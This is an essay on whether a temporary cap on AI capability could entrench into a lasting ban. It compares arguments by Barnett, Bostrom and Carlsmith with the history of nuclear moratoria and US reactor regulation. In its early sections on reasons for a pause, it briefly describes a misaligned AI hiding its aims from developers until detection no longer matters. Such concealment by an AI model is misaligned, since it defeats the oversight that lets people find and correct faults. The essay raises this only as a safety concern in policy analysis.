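# Could a temporary cap on AI become permanent? Precedents from nuclear power, research moratoria and drug approval

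## How a temporary limit on AI could become a lasting ban

A cap on AI capability is a rule that AI systems may not exceed a stated level of capability, though developers may keep building and selling weaker ones. A moratorium, or pause, is a suspension of an activity that its sponsors present as temporary, with or without an end date. The proposals discussed here combine the two by setting a cap at or near human ability and keeping it there until researchers know how to exceed it safely. One objection is that researchers may never learn how, or that the cap may stay in place even if they do. The world would then go without whatever would have come from superhuman AI, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

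The worry that a temporary limit on AI will become permanent applies mostly to fixed limits, which stay in place until somebody agrees to change them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty that limits how much computation may go into training a model, with inspectors tracking AI chips to check compliance. (This Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett whose argument comes up below.) *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a narrower limit, under which companies could automate their own AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. That limit would rise automatically as models age.

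### Why hold AI near human level

The usual reason is alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the basic case: safety work takes time, and if developers at some stage have too little time to make the next stage safe, humanity may not survive the next stage. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

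Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a more specific reason in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A clever system with the wrong aims might realise that its developers would consider them wrong, and hide them until hiding them no longer matters. Engineers normally find faults by running a machine and watching it fail, which does not work if a fault stays hidden until it is too late to fix. Kokotajlo also expects developers to have to stop, reassess and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, and thinks the delays will total much more than a few months.

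Some people would pause AI at human level rather than today because they think AI is not catastrophically dangerous before that point and that human-level AI could help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) is unconvinced by these reasons and thinks a pause at human level would be harder to bring about than an immediate one.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and in the mid-2030s they hold AI for a time at roughly the level of top human experts. Semafor described the plan in July 2026 as a temporary pause, but Rodriguez and Cox note that it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo, who leads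 the project, is not sure that a decade would be enough to solve it, and thinks it probably wouldn't be with only human researchers on the problem. The hope is that a very large population of aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could solve it in time.

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed their own limits on AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legal speed limits on AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but called an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

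### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

A cap would postpone the benefits that superintelligence might bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that superintelligence, if it went well, could produce cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old to youthful health. It could also help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. The objection is strong because of these benefits, but they are only hopes, since nobody has built superintelligence.

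A cap postpones or prevents the gains that superhuman AI would have brought. These forgone benefits are smaller than the benefits of AI as a whole, because AI below the cap stays in use. Kokotajlo argues that even if AI had stopped improving in mid-2026, its spread over the following twenty years would have changed the world about as much as the internet did. Under the *AI 2040* plan, which sets a much higher cap, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and machines produce goods so cheaply that people's material needs are more than met. If that is even roughly right, a cap at expert level forgoes far less than a cap at today's level. Carlsmith is less optimistic than writers who hope that narrower or less autonomous systems could deliver most of what people want from AI, and guesses that the sacrifice will be larger than they hope.

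Delaying a benefit is also different from losing it. If a cap makes a cure arrive ten years late, people who die of the disease in those ten years never get the cure, but everyone who falls ill afterwards does. Bostrom puts the number of people who die each day from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000. That is about 62 million a year, or 620 million over ten years at a constant rate. This figure is an upper bound on the deaths that such a delay could cause through missing cures, since superhuman AI would not prevent every death and would not start preventing them on its first day. Defenders of a cap still have to accept some fraction of these deaths in exchange for safety.

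If the cap never ends, the loss has no such bound. Every later generation goes without the cure too.

How much the difference between a temporary and a permanent cap matters depends on whose interests are considered. For a patient with two years to live, a five-year cap is no better than a permanent one. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence is based on the interests of people now alive, which is one reason short waits mostly come out best in it. For humanity over the long run, a ten-year delay might do only modest harm, while a permanent ban might be among the largest losses imaginable. Someone who would happily accept the delay could therefore reasonably refuse a policy that carried a serious chance of a permanent ban.

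A restriction can also last for a good reason. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, as one form of slowdown, halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety, and notes that this might end some systems permanently "if they were intrinsically unsafe". In that case the cap has worked, and the benefits were never available on acceptable terms. The permanence objection is instead about entrenchment, where a restriction outlasts its stated term or reason because ending it has become politically or practically hard. Justified restrictions and entrenched ones can be hard to tell apart at the time. If regulators keep a cap because they cannot tell whether the newest systems are safe, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reason for the cap has run out.

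### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett built an argument on that difficulty in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay written largely for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk. Barnett distinguishes moratoria on technology that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that later became indefinite bans. The first group includes the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from different organisms), the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. The second includes the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty turned into law in 1963, and many countries' moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit.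 Barnett finds it unclear whether anyone will ever lift the bans in this second group, unless enforcing them becomes infeasible.

These few hand-picked cases show that some limits end and others last, but they are weak evidence of how often each happens. A limit that lasts isn't necessarily entrenched, because the reason for it may still hold. The objection to testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, for example, is about as strong now as it was in 1963.

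Barnett then describes three routes by which AI could end up in the second class:

- Governments could write an indefinite pause into law openly, out of the kind of fear that people now have of human cloning.
- They could impose a pause that they mean to be temporary and then extend it, as happened with Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011.
- They could leave AI development legal and regulate it so strictly that the rules work as an indefinite ban. Barnett's comparison is nuclear power in the United States, where companies may lawfully build new plants but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, in part because regulators can keep tightening the rules without an obvious limit.

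The third outcome is a de facto ban, in which the activity is legal but the conditions on it are so costly or uncertain that almost nobody undertakes it. Nobody has to decide to impose such a ban, so there may never be a vote where opponents could challenge it.

On the second route, Barnett expects the limit to be extended by default, for two reasons. The first is the difficulty of proving that an AI is safe. Safety researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. Barnett knows of no method that could strictly prove a new system free of this fault, and doubts that one will appear without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). If the law requires companies to prove their systems safe before release, Barnett does not expect them to manage it in six months, and doubts that they could in decades, or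 perhaps even centuries.

The second reason is overhang, the computing power and methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The jump grows with the length of the pause, so each year of waiting gives governments more reason to fear ending it, and they may renew it repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. Kokotajlo explained that under the *AI 2040* plan, the parties would destroy data centres built since the deal if it broke down, because otherwise a renewed race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. That provision only covers a collapse of the agreement. A government that wanted to lift the cap in an orderly way would still have to deal with the accumulated hardware.

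Extension is even more likely because people other than those who asked for a temporary pause will have a say in when it ends. Barnett expects some of them to want to keep it for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as fear of losing their jobs or a preference for the way things are. A finding that AI had become safe would not address either concern.

Kokotajlo, who wants a pause, relied in July 2026 on much the same premise about hidden intentions as Barnett's argument from proof. This is a problem for supporters of a cap, because their main reason for wanting one is also a reason to expect it to last. But Barnett's conclusion depends on the law requiring strict proof. A law could instead set a weaker exit condition, meaning a stated finding or test result that lifts the restriction, and then the impossibility of strict proof would not by itself keep the cap in place. Carlsmith,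 who favours restraint, warns fellow advocates against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus before lifting it. Waiting has its own dangers, and Carlsmith wants the decision to depend on the harms and benefits of each further delay. Whether a frightened legislature would choose the weaker condition is a political question, and Barnett's argument is strongest if it would not.

Barnett also estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose lasting legal restrictions on the development of advanced AI. To count, the restrictions would have to delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with having no restrictions, and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour for less than $25 in running costs per hour of thought.

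The 10–50% estimate includes restrictions that are not permanent, such as an open-ended one that lasts eleven years. It also covers all futures, including those in which no government restricts AI. The chance that a pause, once adopted, becomes indefinite would therefore have to be higher.

Barnett considers truly permanent prevention separately and does not find it particularly plausible, because a long pause would be very hard to maintain. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban on the hardware raised its cost by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within about a decade. Barnett concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. The essay thus describes political pressures that prolong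 a pause and economic pressures that break it, and the estimate covers restrictions that are long and open-ended but not permanent.

The range is a personal judgement that Barnett made in 2023 with GPT-4 in mind, and it isn't based on a calculation. Barnett expected demands for regulation to intensify as AI improved, and the company proposals of November 2026 fit that expectation. But Scher and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. These facts are relevant to whether governments will adopt a cap, but they aren't much evidence about whether governments would later remove one.

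### Bostrom's version of the worry

Bostrom raises the same possibility more briefly, as the last of fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. In this scenario, a moratorium that its backers presented as brief, to let society and safety work catch up, "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments extend it indefinitely without ever formally making it permanent. Bostrom uses "de facto" more loosely than in the nuclear example, to mean any ban that turns out to be permanent in practice. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is.

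Bostrom suggests in a footnote how a temporary delay could become permanent without anyone wanting it to. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the edge of the cold water. The people in charge of launching superintelligence could likewise postpone it when the date arrives, then postpone it again on the rescheduled date. Even people whose preferences stay consistent over time could produce the same result. If the decision-makers are always neither very old nor very sick, waiting a few more decades may always be in their own interest, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement where several actors could each go ahead. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international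 body with broad discretion over timing.

Permanence is only one of the fourteen dangers. A pause might also come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or a signatory to a treaty might cheat. In several of these cases the pause is too weak rather than too entrenched, so a drafter who thinks only about permanence could write a cap that fails when it is needed.

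Barnett and Bostrom offer plausible mechanisms, a short list of precedents and a guess with a wide range. Judging a particular cap also requires knowing whether comparable restrictions in other fields ended, and why. Where a restriction stayed, it matters whether the danger also stayed, or whether people had come to defend the rule or follow it out of habit regardless of the danger. AI may or may not share the features that made the difference. The size of the stakes matters too. A small chance of losing AI's benefits for good could be worth accepting to avoid a large chance of catastrophe, or a small chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting to avoid a large chance of losing the benefits. If the risk of permanence is real, an expiry date, a compulsory review or a well-chosen exit condition might reduce it, or legislators might simply renew whatever restrictions are in force.

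## Nuclear power: moratoria that stayed and licensing that stopped construction

Two of Barnett's precedents come from nuclear power. Germany outlawed nuclear power after a moratorium that was supposed to last three months, but it is a weak example of a temporary measure becoming permanent. The United States never banned reactors, but for decades almost nobody tried to build one. The American case is closer to what AI developers might face, though regulation was only one of several things that stopped construction.

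### Germany's three months

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government declared a three-month moratorium, and eight of Germany's seventeen reactors went offline for safety tests and never ran again. That summer parliament voted 513 to 79 to close those eight permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three ran a few months longer because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they shut down on 15 April 2023.

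A 2002 law already required Germany to give up nuclear power, so the 2011 moratorium is weaker support than it appears for the fear that a pause on AI would become permanent. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) gives the history. Gerhard Schröder's government, which took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to shut every existing one by 2022. In late 2010, Merkel's centre-right coalition passed a law that moved the last shutdown into the 2030s. The moratorium suspended that extension a few months later, and the 2011 law went back to a version of the original plan.

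The moratorium still mattered because it took eight reactors out of service at once, when the old plan would have closed them one by one. It also made closure the default. Politicians who wanted the reactors closed early had needed to argue for it before March 2011, but now those who wanted them open had to argue for restarting old reactors weeks after a meltdown, with an estimated 250,000 protesters on the streets. The courts were too slow to help the owners. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the state had acted unlawfully in ordering the Biblis plant to shut under the moratorium, but by then the plant had been idle for nearly two years and the new law had ended its right to operate.

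Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out. They think people greatly overestimate both the likelihood and the death toll of a nuclear accident, and may be right. But a law with that much support is a different problem from one that survives because nobody can repeal it.

### California's waste condition

California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants has no end date. It applies until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that California was worried about the economics of having nowhere to put the waste, rather than about radiation safety, which is a federal matter.

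The condition probably looked easy to meet. In 1982 Congress required the federal government to start taking spent fuel from utilities in 1998, and it later picked Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the repository site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy*, the Obama administration suspended work on the repository, and Congress has appropriated no money for it since. Most spent fuel is still at the plants that produced it, and California's law was still in force in 2025.

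An exit condition is of little use if it depends on someone who gains nothing by meeting it. Nevada's politicians fought the repository for their own reasons, and no improvement in reactor design could have lifted California's ban. California's legislature could have repealed the law at any time. In 2022 it relented on the state's one remaining nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, voting to keep it running beyond its planned closure in 2025.

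### Bans that ended

Several other places did repeal their bans.

| Place | Restriction | Reversal | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980 decision to close all reactors by 2010 | 2010 vote to allow replacements at existing sites | 30 |
| Belgium | 2003 law against new reactors, with forty-year lives for old ones | Repeal in May 2025 | 22 |
| Montana | 1978 initiative requiring a statewide vote on any plant | Repeal in 2021 | 43 |
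| Wisconsin | 1983 moratorium | Repeal in 2016 | 33 |
| Kentucky | 1984 moratorium | Repeal in 2017 | 33 |
| Illinois | 1987 moratorium | Small reactors allowed in 2023, large ones in 2026 | 39 |
| West Virginia | 1996 ban | Repeal in 2022 | 26 |

The seven bans in the table lasted a median of 33 years. The median for all bans must be longer, because the table leaves out those still in force. All seven lasted well beyond the ten-year threshold in Barnett's estimate, and none was permanent.

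The bans in Wisconsin, Kentucky, Illinois and West Virginia all had a waste-disposal condition much like California's. The federal government never met it, and legislators in all four states eventually changed the law instead. In Sweden, ten of the country's twelve reactors were still running in 2010, the deadline politicians had set for closing them all.

None of these places has finished a new reactor since repealing its ban, though Sweden repealed its ban sixteen years ago. Lifting a ban lets companies build again, but they still need customers, lenders and people who know how to build reactors.

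### Permission in two steps

Since 1954, US federal law has allowed private companies to build and own reactors if they get a licence. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both issued these licences and promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took over as regulator.

During the building boom of the 1960s and 1970s, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. It applied for the construction permit with a preliminary design and did much of the detailed engineering while it built. This let companies start early, but in the years before the operating licence was granted, the regulator could learn something new and ask for changes. The company had little bargaining power by the end, because a reactor without an operating licence is worth almost nothing.

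In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review the environmental effects of every plant properly. The commission rewrote its regulations. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a count of 88 reactors that the ruling affected, all already in permitting, construction or licensing.

### A radiation rule with no stopping point

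American nuclear plants must keep the radiation exposure of workers and the public within dose limits. They must also keep exposure below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the ALARA principle has applied in the United States for fifty years and that regulators around the world have adopted it.

ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Researchers can see this relationship at high doses, for example among survivors of the atomic bombs, but not at very low doses, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway and a tiny increase is too small to detect. So regulators extrapolate from the high doses. If the model is right, every further cut in dose reduces the risk, so the model gives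 engineers no point at which to stop. The word "reasonably" is supposed to set that limit, but what counts as reasonable depends on who is judging and how much money the company has.

The NRC itself made this complaint in July 2026, when it proposed to drop ALARA. It said licensees and inspectors had often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point". The agency publishes a dollar value for avoiding a given dose, which could serve as a stopping point. But companies generally set their own benchmarks well above it, so the industry, not the regulator, caused some of the excess.

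ALARA probably did not make nuclear power unaffordable. The NRC estimates that its whole package of changes to radiation rules would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of the savings went to the country's power reactors, of which there are a little over ninety (hospitals and others would get some), each would save about $100,000 a year, while a new reactor costs billions. The estimate leaves out benefits the agency could not quantify and what designers spent on shielding decades ago.

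### Changing the design during construction

A regulatory ratchet is a process in which regulators add requirements after each scare and seldom remove them. There is good evidence of one in the 1970s. The economist Charles Komanoff counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. An industry group estimated that regulatory changes over the decade roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour in each unit of capacity and tripled the design work. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes both sets of figures, along with a 1980 estimate that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176%.

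Much of the disruption came from making these changes during construction. An engineer who knows in advance that a pipe has to pass through a beam can design the beam with a hole in it. Once the beam is in place, workers have to cut it, reinforce it or reroute the pipe, and other crews may have to wait while the engineers decide which. A nuclear site could have 5,000 workers. In a 1980 survey, craft workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to crowding and clashes with other crews, and almost 6 hours to redoing work.

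Many of the new rules were sensible. Nobody had considered earthquakes when designing nuclear plants until a company proposed building a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Tornado standards had a similar origin. Engineers had also thought a meltdown extremely unlikely, but in March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, when the industry still had relatively little operating experience. A regulator who added no rules in those years would have been negligent. IFP reports an estimate that the safety changes after the accident added 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of materials.

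Regulatory requirements also kept tightening long after the boom. In 2009 Westinghouse had to redesign the containment building of its AP1000 reactor to withstand an aircraft strike, because of an NRC ruling that followed the attacks of September 2001. The company had applied for approval of the design seven years earlier.

But some rules did not tighten. Around 1990 the main international advisory body on radiation cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year to an average of 2. The NRC kept its limit at 5, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare a lower one. In 1985, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, the agency also adopted a rule that it generally had to show a substantial safety gain, worth the cost, before it ordered changes to existing plants.

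### What the reactors cost

American reactors of the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, according to Pielke. By the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months. Costs rose even faster. Researchers usually compare "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night. The figures below are Pielke's and, except for China's, are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

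| Reactors | Build time | Overnight cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960s | 40–60 months | About $1,000 |
| United States, finished after Three Mile Island | Often 150–200 months | Up to nearly $11,000 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 (Georgia) | – | $7,730 |
| France, standard 900-megawatt series | 65–90 months | Modest rise within the series |
| Japan | About 48 months on average | $1,300–2,400 in the 1970s, $2,200–5,700 later |
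| South Korea | 50–79 months for later units | $3,500 at first, $1,690 at the lowest |
| China | – | $5,180 at first, about $1,300 for the latest |

Most of the international figures come from a dataset that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. It covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all the reactors in the world. Earlier studies had looked mainly at the United States and France, and some critics of nuclear power had concluded that reactors naturally get more expensive as designers learn about their dangers. In the larger dataset, the United States is an outlier. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent trend towards higher costs.

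Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) replied that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of a slow project, and that Lovering's team had cherry-picked data and ignored problems with the French figures. The South Korean figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. These complaints are fair, and they make it unsafe to rely on any single country's record. But only very large errors would make the other countries' records look like America's.

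The cost of building American reactors was rising steeply before the Three Mile Island accident, which gets much of the blame. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* notes that costs had already risen by 190% among 48 reactors started in 1967 or later and finished before the accident. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But this comparison doesn't isolate the accident's effect, because the later plants were also bigger projects in worse economic times, and many were already in trouble. If regulation drove up costs, it was therefore mainly the rules of the early 1970s that did so.

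### How much of it was regulation?

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) made the most careful attempt to answer this in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first checked whether costs fell when companies built the same design repeatedly, as official forecasts assume. Across 107 American plants, costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

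Eash-Gates and colleagues next split the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These include engineering services, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not concrete, steel or the labour that installs them. The government database behind the figures lists many reasons, including new safety rules, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspectors and low morale among workers. Pielke attributes most of the 72% to changing requirements. They plausibly explain a good part of it, but Eash-Gates and colleagues did not measure how much.

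They did try to measure it for one component, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They modelled its direct cost from material quantities, prices, wages and how fast workers installed the material, then assigned each change to a cause. Between 1976 and 2017, interference from on-site safety inspection and quality control accounted for roughly 30% of the cost increase, and research and design changes for about another 30%. Most of the rest came from productivity losses, such as crews waiting for materials, that the team could not link directly to safety rules.

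IFP mistakenly applies the 30% figure to the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, when the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a plant's total. But 30% is probably too low an estimate of regulation's full effect on the building's cost, because some of the redesign was partly for safety and some of the lost productivity may have come indirectly from the rules. The study therefore supports the claim that regulation was a major cause of rising costs, but not that it was the only cause or even clearly the largest.

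### Why utilities stopped ordering

The history of orders fits the regulatory explanation less well than the history of costs does. Between 1965 and 1973 American utilities ordered an average of 23 power-generating units a year. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast at least 825 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country has about 100 gigawatts today. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about thirty years.

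Utilities were already deferring and cancelling reactors five years before the Three Mile Island accident. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 and cancelled nine, according to a count quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The main reasons were that utilities expected to sell less electricity than they had planned for, or could not raise the money. Demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, enough to double it every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973 it grew much more slowly, and a utility could find that it no longer needed a reactor it had half built.

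Falling demand only partly explains why utilities cancelled so many reactors. Between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled over 100 nuclear units, more than twice the number of coal units they cancelled, although both kinds of plant faced the same fall in demand. The likely reasons for the difference are reactors' high capital cost, their long construction times and the risk of further changes to the rules.

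High interest rates made long construction times much more expensive. If a company spends its construction budget evenly and borrows at 10%, interest adds about 28% to the bill when the plant takes five years to build, and about 87% when it takes twelve. A regulatory delay that merely raised a company's costs in 1968 could therefore ruin it in 1980, when interest rates were far higher. Because regulation and interest multiplied each other's effects, it makes little sense to assign each a separate share of the added cost.

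Management mattered as well. St Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, and its builders faced the same regulator as other builders. They finished it in six years at $3,100 per kilowatt, a fraction of what the worst projects cost. According to POWER Magazine, Georgia Power blamed citizen opposition and changing regulation when it cancelled two planned reactors at its Vogtle site in 1974, while critics blamed the company's management. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a 1983 study of the whole wave of cancellations by the federal Energy Information Administration, identified problems with demand, finance and regulation.

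Cheap gas came too late to explain the collapse in reactor orders. From 1978 to 1987, federal law restricted the use of gas in new power plants because Congress thought the country was running out of it. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* gives cheap gas, along with the memory of earlier delays, as a main reason why nobody started building a reactor between 1977 and 2013. That may hold for the 1990s and again after 2008, when fracking brought gas prices down.

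Most likely, slow demand and expensive credit ended reactor orders in 1974, and changing rules and poor management then made the surviving projects so slow and costly that utilities wanted no more. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that no electric utility would seriously consider a reactor, which left no new projects for the rules to stop.

American nuclear power is an imperfect case of a de facto ban, because strict licensing alone might not have stopped construction if electricity demand had kept doubling every decade. But once construction had stopped, the halt itself made it harder to start again. When companies finally built two new reactors at Vogtle, they used a newer procedure that combines the construction permit and the operating licence, which is meant to settle the design before work begins. The pair still cost about $35 billion. The US Department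 of Energy attributed the overruns to rework on faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering at the start and a workforce with no experience after a thirty-year gap. The second reactor cost less than the first.

### What the missing reactors would have been worth

Germany offers the best evidence on forgone benefits, because the reactors had already been built and researchers could observe what replaced them. Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants from 2010 to 2017, together with weather, fuel prices and electricity demand. They used it to predict how much each plant would produce each hour with and without the reactor closures. The difference between the two predictions showed that most of the replacement power came from coal plants and imports. They then added up the extra fuel costs, carbon emissions and deaths from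 local air pollution.

In the published study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the social cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. Their 2020 working paper had put it at $12 billion, so the result is sensitive to the team's modelling choices. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes its headline figure from the working paper. *Out of phase*, a summary by emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the effects lasted through 2019 even after allowing for the faster growth of wind and solar power. In the working paper, even the largest estimates of what Germany gained from lower accident risk and less waste were far smaller than the cost.

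These figures compare the closures with a Germany that had no phase-out. They do not measure the cost of the 2011 moratorium, because the 2002 law would have closed most of the same reactors within a few years anyway. The cost of abandoning the lifetime extension falls mainly in the 2020s and 2030s, after the study's data end.

Other estimates are much higher. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the German closures up to March 2026. Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, argues that nuclear power could have prevented up to 10 million deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2015 and could now cost a tenth of what it does. Lang assumes that costs could have kept falling for another half-century as they did in 1954–1967, a period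 that covers only the first 32 gigawatts of reactors. Very few technologies have followed their early cost curve for that long, and the world would also have had to build reactors very quickly.

Lang's figure shouldn't carry much weight, but that doesn't mean the true loss is small. Germany lost reactors that it had already built, whereas the United States mostly lost reactors that nobody ever designed in detail, and no method like Jarvis and colleagues' can estimate the value of those. When a restriction prevents larger benefits, they may be harder to prove afterwards.

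### Loosening the rules since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. It lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. The order set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, four times the 2024 level, and required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. It also set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions.

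By late 2026 the NRC had proposed a great deal and finished rather less:

- In April 2026 it made its mandatory licensing hearings more flexible, in the final rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).
- In July it proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks it may be the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation.
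- In October it allowed companies to support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had finalised under the order.
- In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to novel designs and significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

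The agency has attached expiry dates to some of its regulations. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule*, several will lapse in January 2027 under a conditional sunset clause, and some future regulations will last at most five years.

The proposal to abolish ALARA has drawn the most criticism. The NRC would keep the linear no-threshold model and the dose limits, but would replace the open-ended duty to reduce exposure with set precautions that get stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The American Institute of Physics reported that speakers at an agency meeting expected final rules in November 2026, but the radiation rule had apparently not appeared by early December. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA.

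Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, insists that the agency is removing ambiguity, not lowering safety standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC still accepts the model behind ALARA, in which every dose carries some risk. Representative Diana DeGette, who co-sponsored the ADVANCE Act and wanted faster licensing, thinks the executive branch has gone too far. She told reporters that she opposes any effort "to weaken standards in the name of speed", according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

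The critics are right that this is more than a clarification. The basic dose limits would stay the same, but workers could exceed certain annual limits if they stayed within a limit over several years, and the agency could grant exceptions to the public limits case by case. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* adds that the proposal would raise the dose limits for radioactive releases from plants. It is much harder to say whether any of this would cause measurable harm, because nobody can measure the harm from very low doses.

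The reversal came after the president ordered a reconsideration, at a time when AI data centres were pushing up demand for electricity. New science doesn't explain it. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model and ALARA, and explained that ALARA requires only reasonable measures. In its 2026 proposal, the agency says this description is still true. The NRC is also less independent than it was, because its new rules now go through White House review, according to an NRC (2026) letter to state radiation officials.

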